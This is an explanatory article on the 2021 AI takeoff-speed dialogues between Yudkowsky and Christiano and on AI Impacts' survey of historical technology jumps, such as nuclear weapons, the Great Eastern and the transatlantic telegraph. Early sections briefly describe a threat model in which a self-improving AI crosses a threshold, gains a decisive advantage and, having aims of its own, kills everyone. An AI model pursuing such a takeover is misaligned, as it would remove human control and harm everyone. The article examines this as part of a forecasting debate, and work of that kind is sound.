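# Historical technology jumps as evidence in the 2021 AI takeoff dialogues

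## The 2021 dialogues and their question about past technologies

In September and early October 2021 a small group of researchers and forecasters argued in private chat channels about how advanced artificial intelligence will arrive. The two main opponents were Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Paul Christiano, who ran a small non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Christiano expected weaker AI systems to change the world visibly for years before the strongest ones appeared. Yudkowsky expected ordinary life to go on until some system crossed a threshold, after which events would move too fast for anyone to respond. Both gave technical reasons but also appealed to the history of technology, so the discussion kept returning to atomic bombs, aeroplanes, computer chips, bridges and programs that play Go.

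### The participants and the transcripts

Yudkowsky had already debated the question in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought AI would transform the economy over decades, as earlier machines had. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an April 2022 summary by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, recounts that debate and presents Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradual side. Christiano had made the case for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. For a long while nobody on the other side answered it at length. Fourteen months after the essay, Gloor (2019) was still asking where the replies were, in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* Yudkowsky replied on 14 September 2021, at the request of the AI researcher Richard Ngo, by typing a running commentary into the chat. Christiano joined late that evening and the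 two argued directly.

Others joined over the following weeks. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took part on 20 and 21 September and again from 22 to 24 September. Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute talked with Yudkowsky on 21 and 22 September. A discussion of technology forecasting, which MIRI calls a "multi-day free-for-all" in its index of the conversations, ran from 23 September to 2 October. It included Ngo and Shulman, Rohin Shah of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, and Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares of MIRI.

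The series appeared online as *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. MIRI (2021) posted the first transcript on takeoff on 22 November 2021, and the last instalments went up on 28 February 2022, according to MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022). Ngo and Yudkowsky, introducing the first instalment, describe the texts as a complete record of several Discord channels, with little editing beyond fixes to typos and a handful of confusing sentences. The messages are quick and sometimes irritable, and their writers change their minds as they go. Within a few messages, for instance, Christiano doubled his estimate of how many years one Go program had jumped ahead of schedule, so it would be a mistake to hold either side to every number.

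### Two views of takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. According to AI Impacts, a Berkeley research project, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs as slow if they last decades or centuries, moderate if they last months or years, and fast if they last minutes to days. Christiano instead calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years means growing roughly 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be far faster than anything in economic history. "Gradual" and "abrupt" are therefore less misleading terms for the disagreement in the dialogues.

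On the gradualist view, the world will get very powerful AI some years before it gets overwhelmingly powerful AI. A slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build and usually worth nearly as much, so somebody will build it and profit from it first. In the exchange of 14 September (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Christiano predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", each speeding up programming. He expected that by the time AI contributed as much to AI research as humans do, its impact would be doubling about once a year, and that the doublings would then shorten to six months and later three. He also expected companies to be investing perhaps trillions of dollars by that stage, and it is hard for one team to leap far ahead of an industry that has already tried all the inexpensive improvements. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave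 a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

On the abrupt view, AI can cross a threshold to overwhelming capability without any precursor of comparable impact. Yudkowsky did not deny that precursors will exist, but argued that they prove little, because a system with 95 percent of the final technology need not have 10 percent of its effect. He compared this to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom splits some average number of others. The reaction dies away if that number is 0.999 but grows without further help if it is 1.001. Yudkowsky thought an AI that improves its own design could behave similarly. Economic growth might give no warning either, since regulators and slow-moving institutions would keep half-finished AI out of housing, medicine and transport. He therefore expected growth to stay at its ordinary rate until an AI with aims of its own killed everyone.

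Christiano and Yudkowsky were closer than they might seem on the length of the final sprint, as Cotra noticed in their conversation on 21 September. Christiano ruled out two hours and thought two years likely, while Yudkowsky would not rule out anything between two hours and two years. They disagreed more sharply about the time before the sprint, and whether systems that could transform the world slowly would exist and be at work well before a system that could do it quickly.

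Alexander explains that if takeoff is gradual, people will see it coming, will be able to test systems somewhat weaker than humans, and can involve governments before the danger is extreme. If takeoff is abrupt, they won't have these opportunities, so the methods for controlling the system must be ready in advance. Whoever builds it first may also gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals.

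### A request for examples

Christiano brought history into the dispute in his 2018 essay. One argument for abrupt takeoff is that general intelligence depends on a "secret sauce", a key insight without which AI stays fairly useless and with which it suddenly works. Christiano replied that this pattern "doesn't seem common historically" and asked the argument's defenders for some canonical examples that both sides could discuss.

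Yudkowsky answered three and a half years later with a list, putting a question mark after each item as though it were obvious: humans and chimpanzees; fission weapons; AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016; the Wright brothers, with their wind tunnel and their attention to stability; and AlphaFold 2, a later DeepMind program whose predictions of protein shapes shocked specialists who had already seen its predecessor. He then listed humans and chimpanzees again because he thought that case was the most important. He also objected that Christiano's essay treated smooth progress as the natural default without saying which technologies had been smooth, so nobody could challenge the comparison.

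On 21 September Christiano said that on his view AI would be like early computers, modern semiconductors, aeroplanes, rockets, cars, trains, factories, solar panels or genome sequencing, "or basically anything else", while on Yudkowsky's view it would be like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky suspected that these examples had been selected, since people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one. Christiano denied that anybody had handpicked them, and asked for an example, other than nuclear weapons, of a technology with the kind of sudden impact that Yudkowsky was predicting.

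Yudkowsky replied that the Wright Flyer was as good an example as the atomic bomb. He then asked whether Christiano would dismiss the bomb too, since somebody could surely draw a graph that made it look ordinary. Christiano answered that the Flyer had to become much better before it mattered to anyone. He said the bomb was more sudden than almost anything else, but that even it had taken years and a very large budget.

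Yudkowsky mostly listed occasions when something that had not worked began to work, whereas Christiano wanted occasions when the world changed soon afterward as a result. Christiano and colleagues described this as a contrast between "innovation", a new idea from a small effort, and "industry", steady improvement by a large, well-funded field. Christiano held that innovations generally start small and turn into industries before they have large effects. A case like the Wright Flyer can therefore support or undermine Yudkowsky's view, depending on whether one measures flight itself or its consequences.

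Neither man relied entirely on precedent. Yudkowsky said that AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with something like the breadth of human thought) would be different from coal or nuclear weapons, and that this was the reason to fear it more. Christiano asked about old technologies mainly to find out what Yudkowsky expected, and would have been satisfied with the answer that AGI was unlike all of them. This leaves open how much a long list of other technologies should count as evidence about a new one that may be special.

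### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new case to base a forecast on. The base rate is how often the event in question happened within that set. For example, someone who wants to know whether a kitchen renovation will run late, and knows nothing about the builder, might look at the last hundred renovations in town. Those renovations are the reference class, and if seventy ran late, the base rate is 70 percent.

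Two participants in the long conversation that Christiano, Ngo and colleagues published gave everyday examples that support opposite conclusions. Shah considered the randomly chosen claim that Alice, a real person somewhere in the United States, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Knowing nothing else about Alice, one should put the chance below 10 percent, because most people have no such skeleton. Learning that she loves Halloween should raise the estimate a little, and learning that she runs a haunted house every October should raise it a lot. Shah thought AI was like Alice before anyone learns that she loves Halloween, because most technologies have improved continuously and nothing yet known about AI justified moving far from that starting point.

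Bensinger's example was a customer who walks into a bookshop and worries that it may not have the right book because most shops do not sell books. The statistic is true but useless to anyone who knows what kind of shop this is. Bensinger applied the same reasoning to AGI. Human intelligence has already taken over the world once, so the fact that the steam engine and the telescope did not do so tells us almost nothing about a machine with the same kind of ability.

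Each example is sound within its limits. Shah and Bensinger would both agree that a forecast should start from a base rate and move away from it once better information arrives, but they disagreed about whether that information had arrived. The risk is that each side picks the reference class that gives the answer it wanted, a habit that Alexander and others call "reference class tennis". In Alexander's parody, one player argues that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, and the other argues that it will be fast because it is dangerous, like a tiger.

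### The search for jumps at AI Impacts

Counting past cases systematically is a partial remedy for arguing from favourite examples. AI Impacts began doing this in February 2015, six years before the dialogues, when it opened a page for cases of abrupt technological progress that became its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The organisation had ties to both camps, since Katja Grace and Christiano founded it in 2014 and it was based at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. The project was meant to find out how common such jumps are and whether anything predicts where they occur. Its practical reason was that if advanced AI comes through a large jump, it is more likely to arrive early, surprise people and shift power, in which case research should focus more on preparation and warning signs than on extrapolating dates. The other reason was that people disagreed about the matter, and evidence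 might bring them closer.

The plan was to use how often other technologies jumped as a baseline, then adjust it for what is known about AI in particular. Shah followed the same procedure with Alice on a smaller scale.

In August 2015 Grace (2015), in *Introducing research bounties*, offered money for examples of abrupt technological progress. The terms in AI Impacts (2015) were $50 to $500 for a good example in the form "A caused abrupt progress in metric B", where a metric is any quantity whose progress can be tracked over time. The best examples would show more than twenty times the normal annual progress, in less than a year, and in a broad category of technology rather than one version of one product. AI Impacts then knew of two good examples. Nuclear weapons had delivered about 6,000 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate in explosive power for a given weight, and high-temperature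 superconductors had sharply raised the temperature at which a material can carry current without resistance. Another example as good as nuclear weapons would earn about $500. Hsu, in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, described the offer in *Discover* magazine and noted that some of the project's money came from Elon Musk. The offer closed in November 2016.

When Christiano asked Yudkowsky for an example other than nuclear weapons, AI Impacts, a project Christiano had helped to found, had already publicly offered cash for such examples and had found some. By its last substantial update, in April 2020, it had examined 38 trends and had found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. Its researchers had looked where they thought jumps were likely, so the frequency they found is at best a loose upper limit for similar technologies.

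A gradualist can point out that a search for jumps found only ten large ones, even with a reward on offer. A defender of the abrupt view can answer that those ten did happen, that one of them was the atomic bomb, and that a decisive jump needs to happen only once. The open questions are whether the rarity of large jumps favours gradualism about AI, and whether the few real ones show that decisive jumps happen.

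## Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

The count of ten large jumps depends on how jumps are measured, and other people might reasonably have made different choices in measuring them. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* is the fullest account of the procedure, as it stood in December 2019. The procedure is to estimate how fast a quantity had been improving over a long period, then calculate how many years that pace would have needed to reach a new record. If the answer is far longer than the time that actually passed, the record was a jump.

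### From a suggestion to a number

The researchers first collected around ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, talking to friends, offering cash for submissions, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends. Some suggestions named a technology, such as the Burj Khalifa, and others named a trend, such as the height of buildings. The researchers had not yet properly examined about fifty of them when they wrote up the method.

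Measuring a suggested jump requires choosing a metric. A new cotton gin, the machine that removes seeds from cotton, might raise the amount a worker gins in a day, lower the cost of ginning a dollar's worth of cotton, or change the number of injuries, and each of these has its own graph. The researchers preferred metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data, and the availability of data often determined the choice.

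*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) avoids metrics that would jump for trivial reasons, such as the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household found the cheapest shop. It also avoids near-copies of metrics already known to have jumped, because these are easy to invent. If explosive power per gram jumps, so does explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb. For the same reason, Grace considered the number of separate events more interesting than the number of trends they disturbed.

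AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also excludes first appearances, since every metric that begins at zero has one. When the first Xootr scooter was finished, the number in the world went from zero to one, and because there had been no earlier progress, the measure would score that jump as infinitely many years. The exclusion matters to the dispute about AI because people who expect an abrupt takeoff often have a first appearance in mind. The researchers answered that anything new and important would also raise some broader metric that people already tracked, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, but they acknowledged that they might not have looked properly at metrics that broad.

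The researchers next calculate the past rate by choosing a stretch of history that seems to form a single trend and averaging the progress between its first and last points. They normally treat the trend as either a straight line, which adds the same amount every year, or an exponential, which multiplies by the same factor every year. They treat any curve that does not bend upward as a straight line, and in doubtful cases they lean toward the exponential.

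They keep the same rate after one surprising record, but begin a new, faster trend after two in a row. The Egyptian pyramids show the effect of this rule. The Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres after seven thousand years in which the tallest structures had grown only from five metres to thirteen. The next record, the Meidum Pyramid, also counted as a jump of more than a thousand years because it was still measured against the old, slow rate. Grace did not treat it as a clear case because the trend after Djoser was uncertain.

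The calculation needs five numbers. Call the value at the start of the trend *m₀* and the last record before the new one *m*, with *T* years between them. The new record is *M*, and it arrives *t* years after *m*. On a straight line:

jump in years = (*M* − *m*) ÷ *r* − *t*, where *r* = (*m* − *m₀*) ÷ *T*

On an exponential, logarithms take the place of differences:

jump in years = ln(*M* ÷ *m*) ÷ *g* − *t*, where *g* = ln(*m* ÷ *m₀*) ÷ *T*

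In AI Impacts' example, a metric had been rising by 2 units a year and reached a record of 600 units five years ago. A new development then takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace, but five years had already passed, so the jump is 95 years, just short of the 100 needed to count as large. The example gives no starting point. If the metric had climbed from 400 to 600 over the previous century, which is also 2 units a year, an exponential trend through those points would make the same record a jump of 66 years.

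Because the measure subtracts the elapsed years, a metric that stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress in one day has a jump of zero. People alive on that day might well call the change abrupt, but on this measure the technology has only caught up with its trend.

The last step is a judgement. The formula gives a number even when the data are very poor, so a researcher decides whether each jump lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend, and calls it "robust" only if it does. Argon flashes made in 1943 beat the earlier record for brightness by roughly a thousand years of progress, but Grace did not call the jump robust because the trend before it rested on too little data. Historians' figures for book production are fifty or a hundred years apart, and a noisy series like that will sometimes be a century ahead of its trend without anything remarkable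 having happened. When the earlier trend is vague, a jump has to be bigger to count as robust. Grace expected more checking to turn up many small errors, but would have been surprised if the list of ten had gained or lost more than three entries.

### How the choice of curve changes the answer

The relative effectiveness factor, a standard metric for explosives, is the weight of TNT that matches the effect of one unit of weight of the explosive. In Grace's rounded figures, it rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons then had a factor of around 4,500.

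If the earlier trend was exponential, the earlier progress amounts to two doublings in 1,000 years, or one every 500. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes a little over eleven doublings, so the jump equals about 5,600 years of earlier progress. If the trend was linear, the earlier pace was 0.0015 units a year, and the jump equals about three million years.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of earlier progress on an exponential trend. This is higher than 5,600 because the unrounded data show a slower climb, from 0.5 for gunpowder around the year 800 to about 1.85 for the best chemical explosive in 1942. AI Impacts also fitted a straight line and an exponential that ignored the early gunpowder, and every version gave more than 3,000 years. The bomb is therefore a large jump on any of these trends. The exact number means much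 less, since 1,100 years of data can't show how explosives would have improved over the next 7,000.

For any metric that rises, a straight line gives a bigger jump than an exponential through the same points, because the exponential already predicts a larger gain each year. For a metric that falls, the order reverses. Nuño Sempere, who studied several trends independently in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, measured the record time for travelling around the world both ways. The first record by aeroplane, in 1931, was 11 years ahead of the trend on a straight line and 40.5 years ahead on a logarithmic scale, where halving the time always counts as the same amount of progress. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead on the straight line and 27.5 on the logarithmic scale, so whether the first human spaceflight was a jump depends on the scale. Sempere preferred the logarithmic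 version, partly because the straight line would eventually predict negative travel times.

The hardest case is the SS *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship that the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched in 1858. It had roughly six times the tonnage of the biggest ships before it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* has no long series for ships in general, so it uses the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. AI Impacts reasoned that the record for all ships can never be lower than the naval record. In 1855 the largest ship in the world, the liner *Persia*, was only slightly bigger than the navy's largest, so the record for all ships could not have been rising much faster than the navy's up to then.

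Naval tonnage grew from 1,522 in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or about 0.43 percent a year. At that rate, reaching the *Great Eastern*'s 22,990 tons would have taken another 419 years. The ship came only three years later, so it was a jump of 416 years. Using displacement instead of tonnage gives 407 years. Assuming linear rather than exponential growth between the same two tonnages would give nearly 1,800 years.

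The naval figures do not follow an exponential very well, though. They bend upward more steeply, in a way that resembles a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. If one plots 1 divided by the cube of the tonnage, the points fall on a fairly straight line that slopes down to zero, meaning a ship of unlimited size, in about 1869. The curve reaches the *Great Eastern*'s 22,990 tons only weeks before that date, so the ship was about 11 years early by tonnage, and 13 by weight. Neither figure could have been much larger, even for a bigger ship, because this kind of curve reaches every possible size within those years.

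It is debatable whether this removes the jump. The hyperbola fits two centuries of warships better than the exponential does, and measured against it, the navy's own series has no jumps above ten years, while there are many measured against the exponential. But the hyperbola also predicted something impossible within a few years of the launch, so it is a poor guide to what a sensible person should have expected in 1858. It also cannot show a big jump near its end date, however large a ship is built. Grace kept the *Great Eastern* on the list because the project usually assumes a linear or exponential trend, but was unsure what to make of an absurdly large ship appearing just before the hyperbolic trend ended.

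Brunel's *Great Eastern* was 41 years ahead of other ships by length, although its jump equalled 416 years of earlier progress. Sempere found that nobody built a longer ship until 1899, and its tonnage record lasted until 1901. Shipbuilding had sped up so much that it made four centuries of progress, at the old rate, in four decades. A jump of a hundred years, in the survey's sense, means a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and others may catch up much sooner.

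### Jumps, changes of pace and the choice of metric

The *Great Eastern* is a clear example of a jump in level. It was far above the trend in ship size, and nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years. It failed commercially, and no rush to build giant ships followed.

The rate of progress can change lastingly with hardly any jump. Airspeed records rose by about 16 miles an hour each year until the British Fairey Delta 2 set a new one in 1956, and by about 129 miles an hour each year afterward, according to AI Impacts, although the 1956 record was only 19 years ahead of the trend. The growth of land speed records went from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars. Yet no single record was ten years ahead of a straight line through all of them, because the new records came so close together that each one raised the average against which the next was measured.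 After the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, and Grace thought this change was clearer than any jump in the number of books.

Jumps often coincide with changes in the pace of progress. When a new superconductor gave a 140-year jump in 1987, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts also went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7 degrees a year. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change of pace at some point, and in 14 of the 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. If that holds up, a jump is evidence that more fast progress is on the way. Grace wanted somebody to check the count before anyone relied on it.

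How often people take readings also affects whether a graph shows a jump or fast, smooth growth. If a metric climbs smoothly but very fast between two widely spaced measurements, the second will look like a jump. In 1957 a rocket test sent metal pellets away from the Earth, and they kept going. The researchers chose, somewhat arbitrarily, to record the pellets' altitude after one day, which produced a 35-year jump. A different interval would have changed that figure.

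Christiano expected AI progress to speed up, so a change in the pace of past technologies doesn't count against the gradualist view of takeoff. A jump in level without warning is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

One invention can also be a huge jump on one metric and no progress on another. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a 140-character message. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace worked out that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

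Nuclear weapons are the most important case of this kind. AI Impacts found a jump of 7,000 years in their explosive power for a given weight, but no clear gain in explosive power for a given price. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The same energy from the early atomic bombs cost about $16,800 counting only the cost of making one more bomb, or about $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs that existed by 1946. These estimates are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. There is also no long series of prices from which to calculate a jump.

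The researchers looked at cost because some theories of smooth progress predict steady gains in value for money much more strongly than steady gains in any single physical property. In the discussion that Christiano and colleagues published, Christiano's claim was about the metrics that people "care about or track". A jump in explosive density is therefore weaker evidence against gradualism than a jump in value for money. But unless the metrics are chosen before looking at the graphs, "the metrics people care about" could come to mean "the metrics that did not jump". Christiano also suggested that the two men might not differ much about the lumpiness of most progress, which one would call "pretty smooth" and the other "pretty lumpy". Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress gives both the same number to discuss, but it cannot show whether a jump of a given size would lead to a fast takeoff.

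### What selecting suspected jumps does to the sample

The researchers deliberately looked for jumps and had no formal procedure for choosing cases. AI Impacts described the sample as "heavily skewed" toward large jumps.

About a third of the trends had a large, robust jump, but the rate among ordinary technologies is probably lower, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. For this reason, AI Impacts calls its result a "loose upper bound".

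Nobody knows how far the true figure is below this bound, but there are reasons to doubt that it is much lower. The hunches may not have been very good. Grace reported that suggested jumps often turned out to be ordinary progress, while others turned up where the researchers were not especially looking. If suggestions carry little information, choosing by them skews the sample only slightly, and the figure of a third is closer to an unbiased estimate than it seems. The researchers also looked at some trends over fairly short periods and could have missed jumps outside them. They excluded some early points because they suspected that older data were missing, and set aside as not robust many possible jumps that may have been real but were poorly recorded. These omissions lower the figure, which works against the effect of the selection.

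Selection also interferes with comparisons inside the sample. Jumps were several times more common in the survey's metrics for product features, such as the size of ships, than in its other metrics. Products may really jump more often, or outsiders may just be better at noticing an exceptional ship than an exceptional laboratory result. In the second case, the product trends that reached the survey were the ones that had jumped, while the technical trends were closer to a random sample. A ship's size is also easier to look up than its value, so a jump in size is easier to find.

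Sempere ran into the same difficulty with the *Great Eastern*, which had come to notice because it was surprising and so was little use for estimating how common such ships are. Sempere proposed working through lists compiled without jumps in mind, such as Wikipedia's lists of the branches of science and engineering.

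## What the AI Impacts survey found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from building heights to deaths from syphilis. In 20 of the trends, at least one new record came ten or more years earlier than the past trend predicted. The researchers counted 88 such jumps, and in 39 of them the lead was a century or more. Many of the trends were so short or patchy that a lead of that size might mean little, and Grace judged only 20 of the 88 jumps to be robust, 14 of which were also large.

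One event can cause jumps in several trends. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, and the 14 large, robust jumps came from ten events. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the 14, because the researchers kept three records of the tallest structure, which coincide until long after the pyramids. The *Great Eastern* accounts for two, in tonnage and displacement. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic also accounts for two, because it set records for both passengers and military loads.

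### The ten events

Grace (2020) lists the ten events by date. The sizes here are those that the researchers calculated for each trend.

| Event | Date | Metric | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | about 9,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
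| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by man-made means | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military loads across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
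| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of military loads across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Five more events produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years: the warship HMS *Warrior* in 1860, the Eiffel Tower in 1889, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft in 1956, the metal pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in 2009.

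The size of a jump is a poor guide to its importance. The German army built the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away, which required sending shells about 25 miles up. The shells were small, the barrel soon wore out, and the gun could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. It seems to have been meant to frighten Parisians. Grace suggested that such a shot may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth firing, in which case the altitude record depended as much on what armies wanted as on what engineers could do.

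The pyramids show that a jump can be followed by a very long period of little progress. After Djoser's, four more pyramids each broke the height record, raising it from 62.5 to 146.5 metres within about a century. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later, or anything more than a fifth taller until the Eiffel Tower.

The Eiffel Tower missed the list of ten because the size of its jump depends on whether one counts buildings that have fallen down. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the tower about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest one standing. In the first series, builders had barely improved on Lincoln Cathedral in almost six centuries, so the earlier trend was almost flat. In the second, the record dropped when old spires were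 lost, and builders were raising it again in the 1870s and 1880s. Rouen Cathedral counts as a jump of 307 years in that second series, although it beat the previous tallest standing structure by less than four metres. Grace did not count Rouen as robust, and examples like it are why the ten events deserve more attention than the 39 large jumps.

### Bridges

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* tracks the longest span, meaning the distance between two neighbouring supports. Span length is a better sign of technical progress than total length because a builder with more money can easily add spans but cannot so easily lengthen them. The paper combines Wikipedia's lists for five types of bridge. The longest span grew by about 0.25 feet a year before 1826 and by about 35 feet a year afterward, with no clear turning point.

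The data fit neither a straight line nor an exponential, so the researchers divided them into five periods and fitted a straight line to each. This gave eight jumps. The largest were the Chakzam Bridge of 1430, at 2,230 years, and the Great Suspension Bridge of 1834, at 403 years. The Menai Suspension Bridge of 1826 was a jump of 146 years, the George Washington Bridge was 132 years, and the other four were between 14 and 70 years. When the researchers tried different straight lines, the sizes changed and only five of the eight were jumps every time.

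Grace thought that only the George Washington Bridge was clearly out of line with what came before. The figures for the older bridges are larger, but they rest on a thin early record. The George Washington Bridge had a main span of 3,501 feet, almost twice the previous record. Grace offered two possible explanations. The first is that a long span was unusually valuable there, since the bridge carries more motor vehicles than any other in the world. The second is a new design theory. The engineer, Othmar Ammann, reasoned that the weight of a very long deck would itself resist movement, so the deck did not need the usual stiffening trusses. The deck was 12 feet thick, about 1/350 of its length, when 1/60 was normal.

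The George Washington Bridge held the record for six years, until the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 with a span of 4,200 feet. The George Washington Bridge's jump of 132 years is the smallest in the table, and the size of the jumps in its trend depends on which trend line is chosen. A slightly different analysis could remove it more easily than any of the other nine entries.

### The transatlantic telegraph

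Until 1858, every message between Europe and North America went by ship, and the fastest steamships took about nine days. Telegraph lines already ran overland. The businessman Cyrus Field led five attempts to lay a cable across the Atlantic between 1857 and 1866. One of the two attempts in 1858 succeeded, but the cable failed within weeks.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* estimates the earlier rate of progress from steamship crossings from 1841 onward, because the researchers had no adequate data for the three centuries before. The jump of 2,085 years is therefore calculated from fewer than twenty years of steamship records. The exact figure means little, but a fall from nine days to less than one is a jump on any reasonable reading of those records.

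The 1866 cable added another 1,335 years of progress at the earlier pace, even though that pace now included the first cable's leap. The second cable was so much faster than the first that the earlier leap is almost invisible on a graph scaled to show both. The eight-year gap between the cables was mostly due to a lack of support, since the public had lost confidence in the scheme. An attempt in 1865 ended when the cable snapped after more than a thousand miles. The *Great Eastern*, which had failed as a passenger ship, laid the lasting cable in 1866. Grace thought Field's persistence might have brought the telegraph across the Atlantic years sooner, but would have made little difference to the size of the jump.

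The choice of metric also contributed. The researchers expected that restricting it to the Atlantic would make a jump more likely, because this excluded systems that worked only on land, such as chains of semaphore towers. The 140-character message length was also somewhat arbitrary. On a broader metric covering all telecommunications since 1840, they found no jump of ten years or more.

### Superconductors

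Physicists first saw a material lose all electrical resistance in 1911, when they cooled mercury to 4.2 kelvin, or about four degrees above absolute zero. Over the next 75 years they found materials that did this at slightly higher temperatures, but none that did it at 30 kelvin or above. A Nobel-winning theory from 1957 appeared to show that no material could lose its resistance at such temperatures.

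In 1986 two researchers who had turned from metal alloys to ceramics containing oxygen found one that superconducted at 35 kelvin. The discovery surprised theorists, but it was only 26 years ahead of the trend, and Grace did not count it as a robust jump. The following year a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* estimates that the record had previously risen by 0.41 kelvin a year. At that rate, the extra 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years. It took one year, so the jump was 140 years.

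Related ceramics soon reached higher temperatures, 105 kelvin in the same year and above 130 by 1993. Grace called this a striking case of a technology bringing a new rate of progress more so than a single jump. However, the new rate did not last at ordinary pressure. The average of 5.7 kelvin a year since 1986 includes records up to 2015, such as that of hydrogen sulphide, which superconducts at high temperatures only under enormous pressure. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*, the record without such pressure stood for more than thirty years. Sabine's Newsletter reports that a team in Texas has now raised it from 133 to 151 kelvin. That gain averages less than 0.6 kelvin a year since 1993, not far above the pace before 1986.

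### Famous inventions without a large jump

AI Impacts suspected that penicillin had caused a jump in progress against syphilis, one of the drug's main early uses, but did not find one. *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) reports that American deaths from the disease fell steeply in the 1940s, but that the sharpest drop came around 1940 and equaled only five years of earlier progress. In June 1942, the United States still had only enough home-produced penicillin for ten patients. Reported cases fell by about 80 percent over fifteen years, and the biggest change in one year equaled four years of earlier progress. The result for cases is weaker than the one for deaths because AI Impacts had only three years of case numbers from before mass production.

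Among syphilis patients who completed treatment, penicillin did not cure a clearly higher share than the older course of arsenic and bismuth, which cured more than 90 percent. But the older course lasted about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. Penicillin took about eight days. Any jump was probably in how much patients had to endure, for which the researchers had no figures. They doubted there was a jump even by that measure, because Salvarsan, an arsenic drug, had also brought an enormous improvement when it began to replace mercury in 1910. Mercury treatment could go on for years and killed many patients.

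Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is reputed to have transformed the American South. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that it was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in pounds of cotton cleaned per worker per day. The estimate is partly a guess, because the researchers had reliable figures only for improved copies made soon afterward. Two obscure predecessors, a foot-powered gin recorded in 1747 and Joseph Eve's self-feeding mill of 1788, looked like jumps of over a thousand years each, but the researchers suspected that this was due to gaps in the eighteenth-century data.

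Other evidence suggests that Whitney's gin was less of a break than its reputation implies. Most plantations had one of the new gins within five years, but some planters used foot gins into the 1860s, partly because Whitney's design damaged the fibre. American cotton production was already growing rapidly before 1793 and stayed on much the same path afterward.

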